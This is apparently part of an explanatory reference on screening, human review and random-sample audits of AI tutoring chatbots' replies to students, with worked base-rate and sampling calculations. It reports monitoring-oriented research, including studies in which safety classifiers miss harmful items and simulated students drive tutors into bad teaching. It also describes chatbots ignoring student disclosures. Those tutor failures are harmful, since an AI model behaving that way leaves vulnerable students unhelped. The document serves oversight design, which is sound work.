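Suppose 100 of the example district's 1,000,000 weekly replies are harmful, including the 10 mishandled disclosures assumed earlier. Most of the other bad replies contain wrong facts, which this kind of screening doesn't look for. If the software catches 90 percent of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it would flag 90 harmful replies and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 10,090 in all.

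If *p* is the prevalence of harmful replies, *d* is the software's detection rate and *f* is the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags, its precision is:

$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

With these figures, precision is 0.00009 ÷ 0.010089, or 0.9 percent. Only 1 flag in 112 is correct, even though the software classifies 99 percent of replies correctly.

At one minute per flag, people would spend about 168 hours a week on review. If each reviewer read for 30 hours, the work would take between five and six people, compared with 105 to approve every reply. If 3 percent of the week's flags came in one hour on Sunday evening, the district would need at least six reviewers on duty to keep the queue from growing.

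If reviewers recognize 70 percent of the correctly flagged replies as harmful, they catch 63 of the 100 harmful replies. The software misses 10, and the reviewers open the other 27 but dismiss them. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Flags per week | Hours of review | Harmful replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10,089 | 168 | 63 of 100 |
| Only 10 replies are harmful | 10,009 | 167 | 6 of 10 |
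| 1,000 replies are harmful | 10,890 | 182 | 630 of 1,000 |
| Software catches 50% | 10,049 | 167 | 35 of 100 |
| Software wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,090 | 18 | 63 of 100 |
| Software wrongly flags 5% | 50,085 | 835 | 63 of 100 |
| Each flag takes 5 minutes | 10,089 | 841 | 63 of 100 |
| Reviewers recognize 44% | 10,089 | 168 | 40 of 100 |

The workload depends almost entirely on how many harmless replies the software flags and how long each flag takes to review. Ten times as many harmful replies would add only about 13 hours. A possible disclosure probably takes more than a minute to review, since the reviewer has to read the conversation, but most false alarms should take less.

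The pessimistic rows are plausible. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of content moderation by AI, two specialized screening models missed many harmful items: Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent. General-purpose models wrongly flagged an average of 32.9 percent of harmless items. At that rate, the example district would need about 183 people to review its flags, more than it would need to approve every reply. But ordinary homework should cause far fewer false alarms than a test built around sensitive content, and some of the tested models were small and old.

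The 44 percent figure comes from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI's judgments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct judgments. If the district's reviewers wrongly passed on 10 percent of harmless flags, schools would get about 1,000 false alerts a week along with the real ones.

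The district could adjust the software's threshold, but reducing wrong flags would mean missing more harmful replies. In the bell-curve model used earlier for reviewers, software that catches 90 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones has a sensitivity of about 3.6. At that sensitivity, a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent would catch 70 percent of harmful replies. The workload would drop to 18 hours, but the reviewers would end up with 49 harmful replies instead of 63. A looser threshold could catch 99 percent but would wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless replies. The district would then need about 56 reviewers to catch six more harmful replies a week.

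Better software improves both rates at once. MagicSchool's staff say they cut false alarms about self-harm and distress by two-thirds. If the example district cut false alarms of every kind by that much and still caught 90 percent of harmful replies, review would take 57 hours a week and need about two people.

Without reviewers, the flags would go straight to teachers. The district's 3,300 or so teachers would each get about three alerts a week. Over a school year, a typical teacher would see about 110 false alerts and only one real one. By spring, teachers would probably no longer open every alert promptly. Chris Rohlfs, a data scientist at MagicSchool, says that teachers stop treating flags as meaningful if too many concern normal content.

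### Gaggle's reviewers and the schools of Lawrence, Kansas

Gaggle has its own reviewers check what its software flags before schools see it. About 1,500 US districts use Gaggle, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). It monitors students' emails, documents and chats on school accounts rather than a chatbot's replies, but its reviewers face the same base-rate problem. McIntosh-Goldman reported that the reviewers pass on less than 3 percent of what the AI flags, and says this gives schools a fortieth of the alerts they would get from AI alone.

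That figure shows how much the reviewers discard, but judging whether they are right to requires looking at what happened to the alerts. Lurye (2025) did this for Lawrence, Kansas, using a public records request, in the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

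If Gaggle's 3 percent also held in Lawrence, its software flagged at least 40,000 items to produce those 1,200 alerts. Officials considered roughly 400 to be real problems, or about 1 percent of 40,000. This is a rough estimate, since the 3 percent is a national figure from a different period, but it is close to the 0.9 percent in the example district. It also suggests that the reviewers screened out many false alarms, since about 1 in 100 of the software's flags was real, compared with about 1 in 3 of the alerts that reached the schools.

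Even so, staff struggled to handle the alerts, which averaged about 28 a week. In December 2023, soon after the district introduced Gaggle, the superintendent said poor training had left staff unprepared and overwhelmed, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. If 28 alerts a week can overwhelm a district's staff, sending them thousands of unchecked ones seems hopeless.

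McIntosh-Goldman claimed that only people can tell the different uses of "hit me" apart. This was a fair criticism of keyword-search software, but current language models can easily distinguish these uses. Human review is easier to defend for messages that remain ambiguous after someone reads the whole conversation, such as a story about a friend that may really be about the student.

Reviewers also need enough time to use their judgment. *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026), a law journal's blog post that opposes Gaggle's monitoring, reports that critics question the reliability of low-paid contractors who have to process hundreds of incidents an hour. Even 200 an hour would leave 18 seconds for each. The example district's reviewers could get through their flags in about 50 hours at that speed, but they could rarely read back through a conversation.

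It is uncertain whether any of this protects students. Lawrence officials say that Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which would be a strong reason to accept 800 false alarms. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Gaggle claims, based on its own measures, to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023. The Knight Institute's *School surveillance systems threaten student privacy* cites the Associated Press's finding that no independent research has confirmed such claims. To test them, researchers would need to know what happened to similar students whose schools didn't use the software, and companies rarely publish even how accurate their alerts are.

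### What false alarms do to students

The calculation for the example district counts a false alarm as a wasted minute, but one can do much more harm to students. In Lawrence, officials called photography students to the principal's office because Gaggle had flagged their work for nudity. Gaggle had already deleted the photos from their school accounts, and the students could show that the flags were wrong only because some had kept copies. Another student was flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

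In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Her school used Gaggle, and police arrested her that morning. According to her family's lawsuit, the authorities interrogated and strip-searched her and didn't let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

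Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, told Lurye that the school hadn't used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But that year Tennessee had passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Once school staff have an alert, they may feel they have to report the message, so a reviewer who understands that it is a joke can prevent an arrest only by not passing it on.

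Alerts about mental health can also have severe consequences. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 cases ended in involuntary hospitalization, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in real danger, but the count doesn't show how many. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children who undergo an involuntary examination remember it as traumatic.

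False alarms could also make students less willing to confide in anyone. A girl who sees a classmate questioned over a photograph might decide not to mention the car.

These harms change which threshold is best. As a made-up example, if reviewers passed on 1,000 false alerts a week and one in 1,000 led to something as serious as an arrest, the district would seriously harm about one student a week by mistake. A district can reduce this harm without catching fewer real cases by having a counselor talk to the student before anyone calls the police, unless someone is in immediate danger.

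### What the software lets through

Nobody reviews the 10 harmful replies a week that the software misses in the example district, and the district's records would look the same if the software had missed 100. People can find these misses only by reading conversations the software didn't flag, as Khan Academy's team does with its random sample.

An early study of a real tutoring chatbot looked reassuring. In *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, Levonian and Henkel (2024) analyzed conversations between more than 8,000 students and Rori, a math tutor used mostly in four African countries. The part of Rori they studied used GPT-3.5 to discuss students' attitudes to learning, for at most about ten turns. They found no objectionable replies from Rori, and the software flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000 student messages. If a flag was serious enough, Rori told the student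 that a person needed to look at the conversation and stopped replying until someone had. This happened only once, because of a false alarm.

Levonian and Henkel also read 48 conversations that had come fairly close to raising a flag. In three of them, a student wrote something that needed correction and the chatbot ignored it or equivocated. These replies contained nothing offensive for the software to detect.

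Today's AI models judge whole conversations much as people do. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people 86.7 percent of the time about whether a reply broke a given rule, while people agreed with one another 88.9 percent of the time. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched human judgments about safety in 269 of 300 conversations from everyday situations. Neither figure shows what share of bad replies an AI would catch, or how many mistakes it would make on a million ordinary homework replies.

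Screening is weaker for faults particular to teaching. *EduZone* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models with requests that hid a risky aim inside schoolwork, such as getting the AI to write an essay to hand in. Existing safeguards generally worked better against conventional dangers than against educational ones, and they improved when the researchers gave them a list of educational risks to look for. An AI classifier agreed closely with two people about how risky the models' answers were, but it was given the risk each conversation was supposed to contain. Software in a school would not have that information.

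Some faults become visible only over several messages. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) used simulated students to push 11 AI models toward bad teaching. Failures in one category, pedagogical harm, rose from 17.7 percent in single exchanges to 77.8 percent in longer conversations. The simulated students were trying to make the tutor fail, so these rates don't apply to ordinary homework. Such failures are hard to screen for because each message can look fine on its own. In one example from the paper, a student solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 asks whether *x* is 2, and the tutor answers that it is 5 and shows every step. The reply is correct and polite, but it leaves the student nothing to work out.

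Disclosures pose a different problem because people disagree about whether software should flag them. In one test of the screening model *GLiGuard* (2026), the harmful items it missed were people's accounts of accidents, injuries or past self-harm. The paper argues that calling these messages safe is defensible because the writers weren't asking for anything dangerous. That makes sense if the aim is to stop an AI from giving dangerous instructions, but a school would want an adult to read some of these messages.

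In *LLM Safety in an Educational Context*, Yeo asked 12 educators to judge 120 conversations between students and a chatbot on Singapore's national learning platform. The educators wanted to know when students described hurtful events at home or school, even if nothing suggested self-harm. They also wanted to see the whole conversation, because some students invent shocking stories to see what the chatbot will do. The project added "student distress" to its list of risks, and Yeo acknowledges that checking the alerts will give teachers more work.

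Omissions, like the chatbot's failure to ask whether the girl was safe, are the hardest faults for software to detect. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges rarely detected missing facts in medical notes. They tried rewording the question, taking votes and optimizing the instructions automatically, but none of this helped enough to be useful. They got better results by having the AI list the facts from the consultation and then check the note for each one. One version of this method caught 36.9 percent of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of complete notes. A slower version caught 24.6 percent and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent.

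A school could use the same method. The software would list what the student had revealed, such as skipping meals and sleeping in a car, and then check whether the chatbot had responded to each. If it ran on every reply and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent, the example district would get about 62,000 false alarms a week. Running it only on conversations in which a student mentions something personal would be much more practical. The software might still miss most omissions, but its short list of what the student had said could help a reviewer more than a general label such as "distress".

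### How the queue affects the reviewer

The software may also change how well reviewers judge cases by choosing which ones they see. Researchers have studied this in learning to defer, a method in which software decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Researchers using this method usually assume that the person is equally accurate whatever the software sends.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Too Much of the Same*. They first showed that the software can pass on some kinds of cases much more often than others. In a set of chest X-rays, about 3 percent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. The software passed on about a tenth of all images, but between 38 and 48 percent of those showing a collapsed lung, because it was less sure about them. This helps people see more of the rare cases, but the images they review are quite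 different from the full set.

The researchers then asked people to sort pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. The analysis covers 226 participants, who each saw 150 images and got no feedback. Smooth galaxies made up 10, 50 or 90 percent of the images, depending on the participant.

People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They correctly identified 79 percent of smooth galaxies when those were rare, 72 percent when the two kinds were balanced, and 62 percent when smooth galaxies made up nine-tenths of the images. This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, in which people miss more of the items that are rare.

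Pesenti and colleagues think a better explanation is the test-taker's effect. A student who has answered C to five multiple-choice questions in a row may doubt that the sixth is also C, and change a correct answer. In the lopsided groups, people who switched answers after a long run of identical ones were more likely to be wrong. This analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is plausible but not established. Tiredness doesn't explain the result, because accuracy didn't change over the session.

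Most flags in the example district's queue are harmless. A reviewer who has dismissed 60 flags in an hour may feel that one of them must have been real and start sending harmless ones to schools. If accuracy on harmless flags fell by 10 percentage points, as it did for smooth galaxies, schools would get about 1,000 more false alerts a week.

The prevalence effect could still lead the same reviewers to dismiss some of the 90 real flags. Which problem is worse probably depends on what the reviewers expect. A new reviewer who assumes the software is usually right may be suspicious of a long run of harmless flags. After a month of almost entirely harmless flags, the same person may hardly look at the next one. Real flags are also much rarer in this queue than the rarer galaxies were in the experiment, so the results may not apply here.

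Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven. The district could tell its reviewers that about 1 flag in 112 is real, which should make long runs of harmless flags less unsettling but might also make the real ones easier to dismiss. Planting known harmful replies would change the mix. If the district added 1,000 to the queue each week, about one item in ten would be harmful, and reviewers would spend about 17 more hours a week reading. To reach the same rate among all 1,000,000 replies, the district would have to plant more than 100,000 harmful ones.

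## What checking a random sample can and cannot show

To find out what its software misses, a district has to read replies that the software didn't flag. The example district has about 990,000 of these a week, far too many to read, so it needs a sampling audit. Auditors have to choose the replies at random, because if teachers send in replies that looked odd to them, the audit will mostly find faults that teachers already notice.

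### Why a large district needs no larger sample

Suppose 5 percent of the example district's replies give away too much of the answer, a teaching fault separate from the 1 percent of replies that are harmful or wrong. If auditors read 1,000 replies, they will find the fault in about 50 on average, but one sample might contain 43 and the next 58. If *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of replies read, about 95 percent of samples give an estimate that differs from *p* by no more than:

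$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true rate *p* is 5 percent and the sample size *n* is 1,000, this margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so the audit would usually report a rate between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. That is close enough for a district to know whether it has a problem.

The formula doesn't include the total number of replies, *N*. Strictly, the margin should be multiplied by √(1 − *n*/*N*), because the auditors have no uncertainty about the replies they have already read. For the example district's 1,000,000 replies, this factor is 0.9995. For a school of 500 students with 10,000 replies a week, it is 0.95, which shrinks the margin only from 1.4 to 1.3 points. For the 460 million replies that ChatGPT sends about schoolwork in a peak week, the margin is still 1.4 points.

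A small school has to read nearly as many replies as a company that serves the whole country. If it takes two minutes to read a reply and the conversation before it, 1,000 replies take about 33 hours. That is little work for a large company but a lot for one school. The school would do better to share an audit with other schools that use the same chatbot in the same way.

Extra reading also buys less and less precision. Halving the margin takes four times as many replies.

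### The rule of three

The formula doesn't work when auditors find no mistakes. It gives a margin of error of zero, as if 1,000 error-free replies proved that the chatbot never makes a mistake.

A better approach is to ask how high the error rate could be without making a clean sample very surprising. If each reply has a chance *p* of being bad, the chance that *n* replies are all fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives:

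$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln(0.05) \approx -2.996$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. If *n* items contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and said it works for samples larger than 30. Manufacturers use it too. Jose (2017), in *Rules of Three and Five*, explains that 30 parts that all pass a test show only that at least 90 percent of parts would pass.

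In the LearnLM trial, no one reported a harmful draft among the 3,617. By the rule of three, the rate of harmful drafts could still be as high as about 1 in 1,200. If the 460 million ChatGPT replies were harmful at that rate, about 380,000 a week would be harmful, and students in the example district would get about 830 of these. This shows that a few thousand replies with no reported harm can't rule out a large number of harmful replies among hundreds of millions. It doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT does harm, because LearnLM and ChatGPT are different systems.

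The bound is also a ceiling, not a best guess, since the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using upper bounds to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. A district that planned for 830 harmful replies a week might hire far too many counselors. The paper recommends starting from whatever else is known, such as how earlier versions of the chatbot behaved, and carrying the full range of uncertainty through the calculation.

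### What a clean sample takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that readers recognize every bad reply. If they catch only a share *d* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*dn*). If readers in the LearnLM trial would catch only half of harmful drafts, they could rule out only rates above 1 in 600.

It also assumes that errors occur independently, but replies in the same conversation tend to go wrong together. The trial's main analysis covers 467 conversations, all of them clean. If each conversation counts as a single observation, up to 1 in 156 conversations could still be harmful.

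In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) rated 1,170 spoken replies that an AI tutor gave to 23 German fifth- and sixth-graders learning to program in Scratch, a language made of visual blocks. They found that 63.8 percent of the replies were entirely correct. If the replies were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.8 points. But the share of correct replies ranged from 46 percent for one child to 94 percent for another, and treating each child as one observation gives a margin of about 6 points. The 1,170 replies therefore give an estimate only about as precise as 270 independent replies would. An auditor learns more from one reply in each of 1,000 conversations than from four replies in each of 250, but this takes longer because the auditor has to read every conversation for context.

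The sample must also resemble the conversations people want to know about. Before the lessons, one of the researchers tested the same tutor in a quiet room by describing typical student errors to it. The tutor overlooked the error in 15.7 percent of the 51 replies that concerned one. With real children, it did so in 61.5 percent of 603 such replies. Google had released a new version of the model in between, which may explain some of the difference, but a tutor that passes a staff test could still do badly with children who mostly answer in a few words. LearnLM's clean record comes from math lessons during the school day, so it is weak evidence of how the tutor would behave with a student at home on a Friday evening.

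A sample can also stop being random if reviewers discard part of it. *Agreement Is Not Validity*, a 2026 paper on K–12 math tutoring, started with 5,000 randomly chosen moments in which students had made errors, but had to discard 22.9 percent of them, mainly because software had confused the speakers or couldn't reliably locate the error. If a school's auditors skip conversations that are hard to follow or in a language they can't read, their estimate applies only to the rest.

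Finally, the chatbot has to stay the same. An audit in September describes a program that the company may have replaced by November.

### Common faults and rare ones

In the example district, 100 of the 1,000,000 weekly replies are harmful, and 10 of those are mishandled disclosures. If auditors read *n* of *N* replies, the chance that they see at least one of *k* bad ones is approximately:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^k$$

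| Replies read in a week | Margin for a 5% teaching fault | Chance of seeing any of 100 harmful replies | Chance of seeing any of 10 mishandled disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.4 points | 9.5% | 1% |
| 5,000 | ±0.6 points | 39% | 5% |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 points | 63% | 10% |
| 30,000 | ±0.2 points | 95% | 26% |

A sample of 1,000 replies measures the teaching fault quite well but will usually contain no harmful replies. Reading 30,000 replies would take about 17 people, even at one minute per reply, and they would find only about three of the 100 harmful ones.

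If the district reads 1,000 replies a week for a 36-week school year, it has a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful reply, provided the rate stays the same. Its chance of seeing at least one mishandled disclosure is only about 30 percent.

Estimating how often a rare fault occurs takes far more reading than finding one example. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) calculate how many items people must label to estimate a rate to within a fifth of its true value. The number is 865 if the rate is 10 percent, about 9,500 if it is 1 percent and about 96,000 if it is 0.1 percent. In the example district, only 0.01 percent of replies are harmful. At that rate, the required sample also depends noticeably on the total number of replies, and auditors would have to read about 490,000, nearly half the week's total.

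A company with access to the model can also forecast rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test question will produce a bad answer, even when that probability is tiny. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of questions increases, and the paper uses this pattern to forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the number of test questions. The forecasts can be no more realistic than the test questions, so a company would need messages that resemble what children write.

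### Reading more where trouble is likely

Auditors can get more from the same number of hours by dividing replies into groups, or strata, and sampling each one separately. If group *h* contains a share *W*ₕ of all replies, and the auditors read *n*ₕ of its replies and find a fault rate of *p*ₕ, the overall rate and its margin are:

$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h p_h \qquad\qquad 1.96\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

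Sampling replies separately by age group or subject would show whether the chatbot does worse with 11-year-olds or in chemistry. But each group needs a full sample of its own, so measuring a 5 percent fault rate to within 1.4 percentage points in each of four age groups takes 4,000 replies, or 1,000 per group.

Grouping replies by a screening score helps more with rare faults. Suppose software scores every reply for signs of a factual error, and the district puts the 20,000 highest-scoring replies in one group and the other 980,000 in a second. Auditors read 200 replies from the first group and find 80 wrong, and they read 800 from the second and find 2 wrong.

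The auditors found that 82 of the 1,000 replies they read were wrong, but this 8.2 percent is well above the overall error rate because they deliberately read a larger share of the suspicious replies. To estimate the overall rate, they have to count each reply as many times as the number of replies it represents, which is 20,000 ÷ 200, or 100, in the high-scoring group and 980,000 ÷ 800, or 1,225, in the other. The 80 wrong replies in the first group and 2 in the second give an estimate of 80 × 100 + 2 × 1,225, or 10,450 wrong replies, about 1.0 percent of the total. The margin of error is roughly 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for 1,000 replies chosen without regard to score.

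Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 2 wrong replies in the low-scoring group, since one more would have added 1,225 to the estimate. Neyman allocation, which is usually the best rule, sets *n*ₕ in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation within it, √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). Nobody knows the standard deviations in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend reading a small pilot sample from each group first. In their simulation, the best designs needed up to half as much reading as a simple random sample. In a study of six Reddit forums, savings were 15 to 42 percent. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) loosely followed Neyman allocation to choose about 1,150 comments each from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube for people to label.

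Auditors can also give each reply its own chance of selection, instead of forming groups, and divide each result by that chance afterward. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest does this every day. An item's chance depends on how many views it had and how risky software rates it. This makes violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as they would be if selection depended only on views. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it, because every item has at least a small chance of selection and the division corrects for differences in those chances.

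Favoring high-risk items too strongly can make an estimate less precise. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, choosing items in proportion to their risk scores nearly halved the margin of error. Raising the scores to the fourth power made the margin almost three times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few low-risk items then counted for so much in the estimate.

### Estimating what the screening missed

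To work out its software's detection rate, a district has to estimate the misses from a separate sample of unflagged replies.

In the example district, the software correctly flags 90 harmful replies and leaves about 990,000 replies unflagged. If auditors read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged replies and find nothing harmful, the software could still have missed up to 990 harmful replies, by the rule of three. It might then be catching as few as 90 of 1,080 harmful replies, or 8 percent. To show that it catches at least half, the auditors would need to read about 33,000 unflagged replies and find nothing harmful. The software actually catches 90 percent, but the district can't afford to prove that with a simple random sample. Reading more of the replies that scored just below the threshold would help.

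Still, even a modest sample can show that a system works badly. Wei and colleagues built a filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords and tested it on 1.7 million comments that people had labeled. Nearly 95 percent of its decisions were correct, but it caught only 33 percent of the toxic comments. They also estimated that Reddit moderators had removed about 10 percent of personal attacks in r/politics and 84 percent in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and counted every removal as justified.

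### Deciding whether to accept a new version

Factories have long used random samples to decide whether to accept a shipment of parts. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests *n* parts and accepts the shipment if no more than *c* are defective. A school or company could do the same with each new version of a chatbot before students use it. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of acceptance is:

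$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose a district wants to reject a chatbot version that gets facts wrong in 1 percent of replies and accept one that does so in 0.1 percent. If the district reads 300 replies and allows no errors, it will accept the bad version only 5 percent of the time, but it will also reject the good one 26 percent of the time. If it reads 630 replies and allows up to two errors, it will still accept the bad version 5 percent of the time but will reject the good one only 3 percent of the time.

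Sequential sampling, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, usually takes less reading. The auditors read one reply at a time and keep a running score. They add ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) for each wrong reply and ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) for each correct one, where *p*₀ is the acceptable error rate and *p*₁ is the unacceptable one. If those rates are 0.1 and 1 percent, a wrong reply adds about 2.3 points and a correct one subtracts about 0.009. For a 5 percent risk of wrongly rejecting a version and the same risk of wrongly accepting one, the auditors reject the version if the score reaches 2.94 and accept it if the score falls to −2.94.

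The auditors can therefore accept a version after 326 correct replies in a row, or reject it if two of the first 185 or so are wrong. On average, they read about 390 replies from a good version and 190 from a bad one. The method is meant for deciding whether to accept a version, and it gives a poor estimate of the error rate. Ruling out rare harm still takes a lot of reading, since the auditors would need tens of thousands of harmless replies to conclude that a version does harm less than once in 10,000.

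### Correcting for the auditors' own mistakes

Auditors miss faults and raise false alarms like any other reviewers. If they catch a share *d* of the faulty replies and wrongly mark a share *f* of the sound ones, the rate they report, *m*, will be *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

$$p=\frac{m-f}{d-f}$$

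The reviewer from the first table in this reference caught 80 percent of bad replies and wrongly marked about 3.2 percent of sound ones. If 5 percent of replies had a teaching fault, an auditor with the same rates would report 7.04 percent. The formula corrects this to (0.0704 − 0.032) ÷ (0.80 − 0.032), or 5 percent. The correction increases the margin of error from 1.4 to about 2.1 percentage points, even if the district knows *d* and *f* exactly.

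To learn *d* and *f*, the district needs a set of replies already known to be good or bad. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to divide such a set between good and bad examples to get the narrowest margin of error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when *d* and *f* are close together, the bottom of the fraction is small and the correction becomes unstable. No formula can therefore make up for reviewers who can barely tell good replies from bad.

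The correction doesn't help much with rare harm. If 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful, the same auditor would mark about 3.21 percent of all replies as harmful, and nearly all of those marks would be false alarms. If the district believed that *f* was 3.1 percent when it was 3.2 percent, it would estimate 1,400 harmful replies a week instead of 100. In a less extreme example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1 percent of items break a rule, and a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all marks wrong. For serious harm, it is better to have a second person check every reply the auditor marks, which takes little extra time because the marked replies are a small share of the sample.

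The same formula works for AI models that rate replies, such as the one that scores Khanmigo's chats. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The model detected 87.1 percent of similar pairs and wrongly matched 3.2 percent of the others, and the researchers used these rates to correct their totals. To allow for similarities among comments on the same paper, they repeatedly drew new samples of whole papers, as a school's auditors could with whole conversations. The correction assumes that the model's error rates stay the same, but a model tested on algebra chats may do much worse on chats about a student's home life.

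### How platforms estimate harmful content

Social media companies have used sampling audits for years. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (Facebook, 2019) describes sampling the content people had seen and labeling it to measure how much broke the company's rules. It compares this to measuring air pollution. Facebook counts views, so a post counts for more when more people see it. Usually only one student sees each reply from a tutoring chatbot, so counting replies is nearly the same as counting views.

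The company turned to this measure because its other numbers didn't include what it had missed. By 2021, software was the first to find more than 97 percent of the hate speech Facebook removed, up from 23.6 percent when the company began reporting the figure. But as Facebook (2021) acknowledged, that percentage doesn't include hate speech that nobody found. Similarly, when a school company advertises how many dangerous messages its software has flagged, the count doesn't include the ones the software missed.

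Facebook had the same problem with rare violations that the example district would have. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) reports that people labeled about 1,000 items a day for most groups of rules. When only 1 item in 10,000 to 100,000 broke a rule, many days' samples contained no violations. The company therefore combined up to 30 days of labels, or about 30,000 items, and reported an upper bound on the violation rate. Combining labels over a longer period would have made a sudden rise harder to notice.

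Pinterest now has AI models do most of the labeling, which lets it measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly. People still check a random part of the sample, and before the company relies on the AI's results, it compares them with the majority vote of three human reviewers.

Changes in how people label can look like changes in what users see. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise in reported nudity, graphic violence and bullying on Facebook largely to changes in reviewers' training and procedures. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in reported nudity on Instagram to better measurement and says that people had seen no more of it than before. A school that retrains its auditors should have them reread part of an old sample so it can tell whether the chatbot got worse or the auditors got stricter.

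Platforms also tend to measure what is easy to recognize. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts bullying only when a reviewer can identify it without a deeper understanding of the context. A school that applied the same rule to disclosures would leave out most of the important ones, including the message about the car.

### Audits of educational chatbots

Published audits of what chatbots tell students seem to be few and small. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, 17.0 percent of the tutor's replies contained a central factual error. None of the replies gave away a complete solution, and 98 percent sounded natural, so a child would have had little reason to doubt them. The children had watched a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong, yet 39 percent trusted its answers to always be correct.

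*AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) describes a chatbot that answered questions on the discussion forum of a large university math course. Students asked 569 questions in about three months. The instructor endorsed 26.3 percent of the chatbot's answers as they were and deleted 44.7 percent. Most of the deleted answers were too complicated or answered a different question from the one the student had meant, but they were technically correct, so a reviewer who checked only facts would have approved them.

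Neither study gives an error rate for the chatbots that schools buy. In one, 23 children each spent 45 minutes with a model that Google has since replaced. The other relied on one instructor's judgment about adult students. Tests with artificial conversations don't give that rate either. Hazra and colleagues had three AI models vote on whether each tutor's reply was harmful, which makes it easy to compare tutors but doesn't show how often real students run into a problem. Companies such as Khan Academy have the data for an audit. A useful audit would report how the company chose the sample, how many unflagged replies it included and how often the auditors caught errors planted in it.

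### Later students and the student already harmed

The main objection to sampling audits is that they come too late for whoever got the bad reply. If the district reads 1,000 replies a week, it has about a 0.3 percent chance of reading any of the three the chatbot sent the girl in the invented conversation. Even if it does, the auditor might open the reply days after the night she was worried about. Pinterest uses its sample only for measurement, so a label never leads to action against a particular post. A school couldn't decently do the same, because an auditor who reads about a child sleeping in a car has to tell someone who can help, however old the message is.

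Supporters of audits can reply that one repair covers every later conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that responses that fell short of the company's standards became 65 to 80 percent less common, depending on the type of conversation. If the example district's chatbot gave away too much in 5 percent of its replies and an update cut that by 65 percent, students would get 32,500 fewer such replies every week, more than any team of reviewers could correct by hand at a similar cost.

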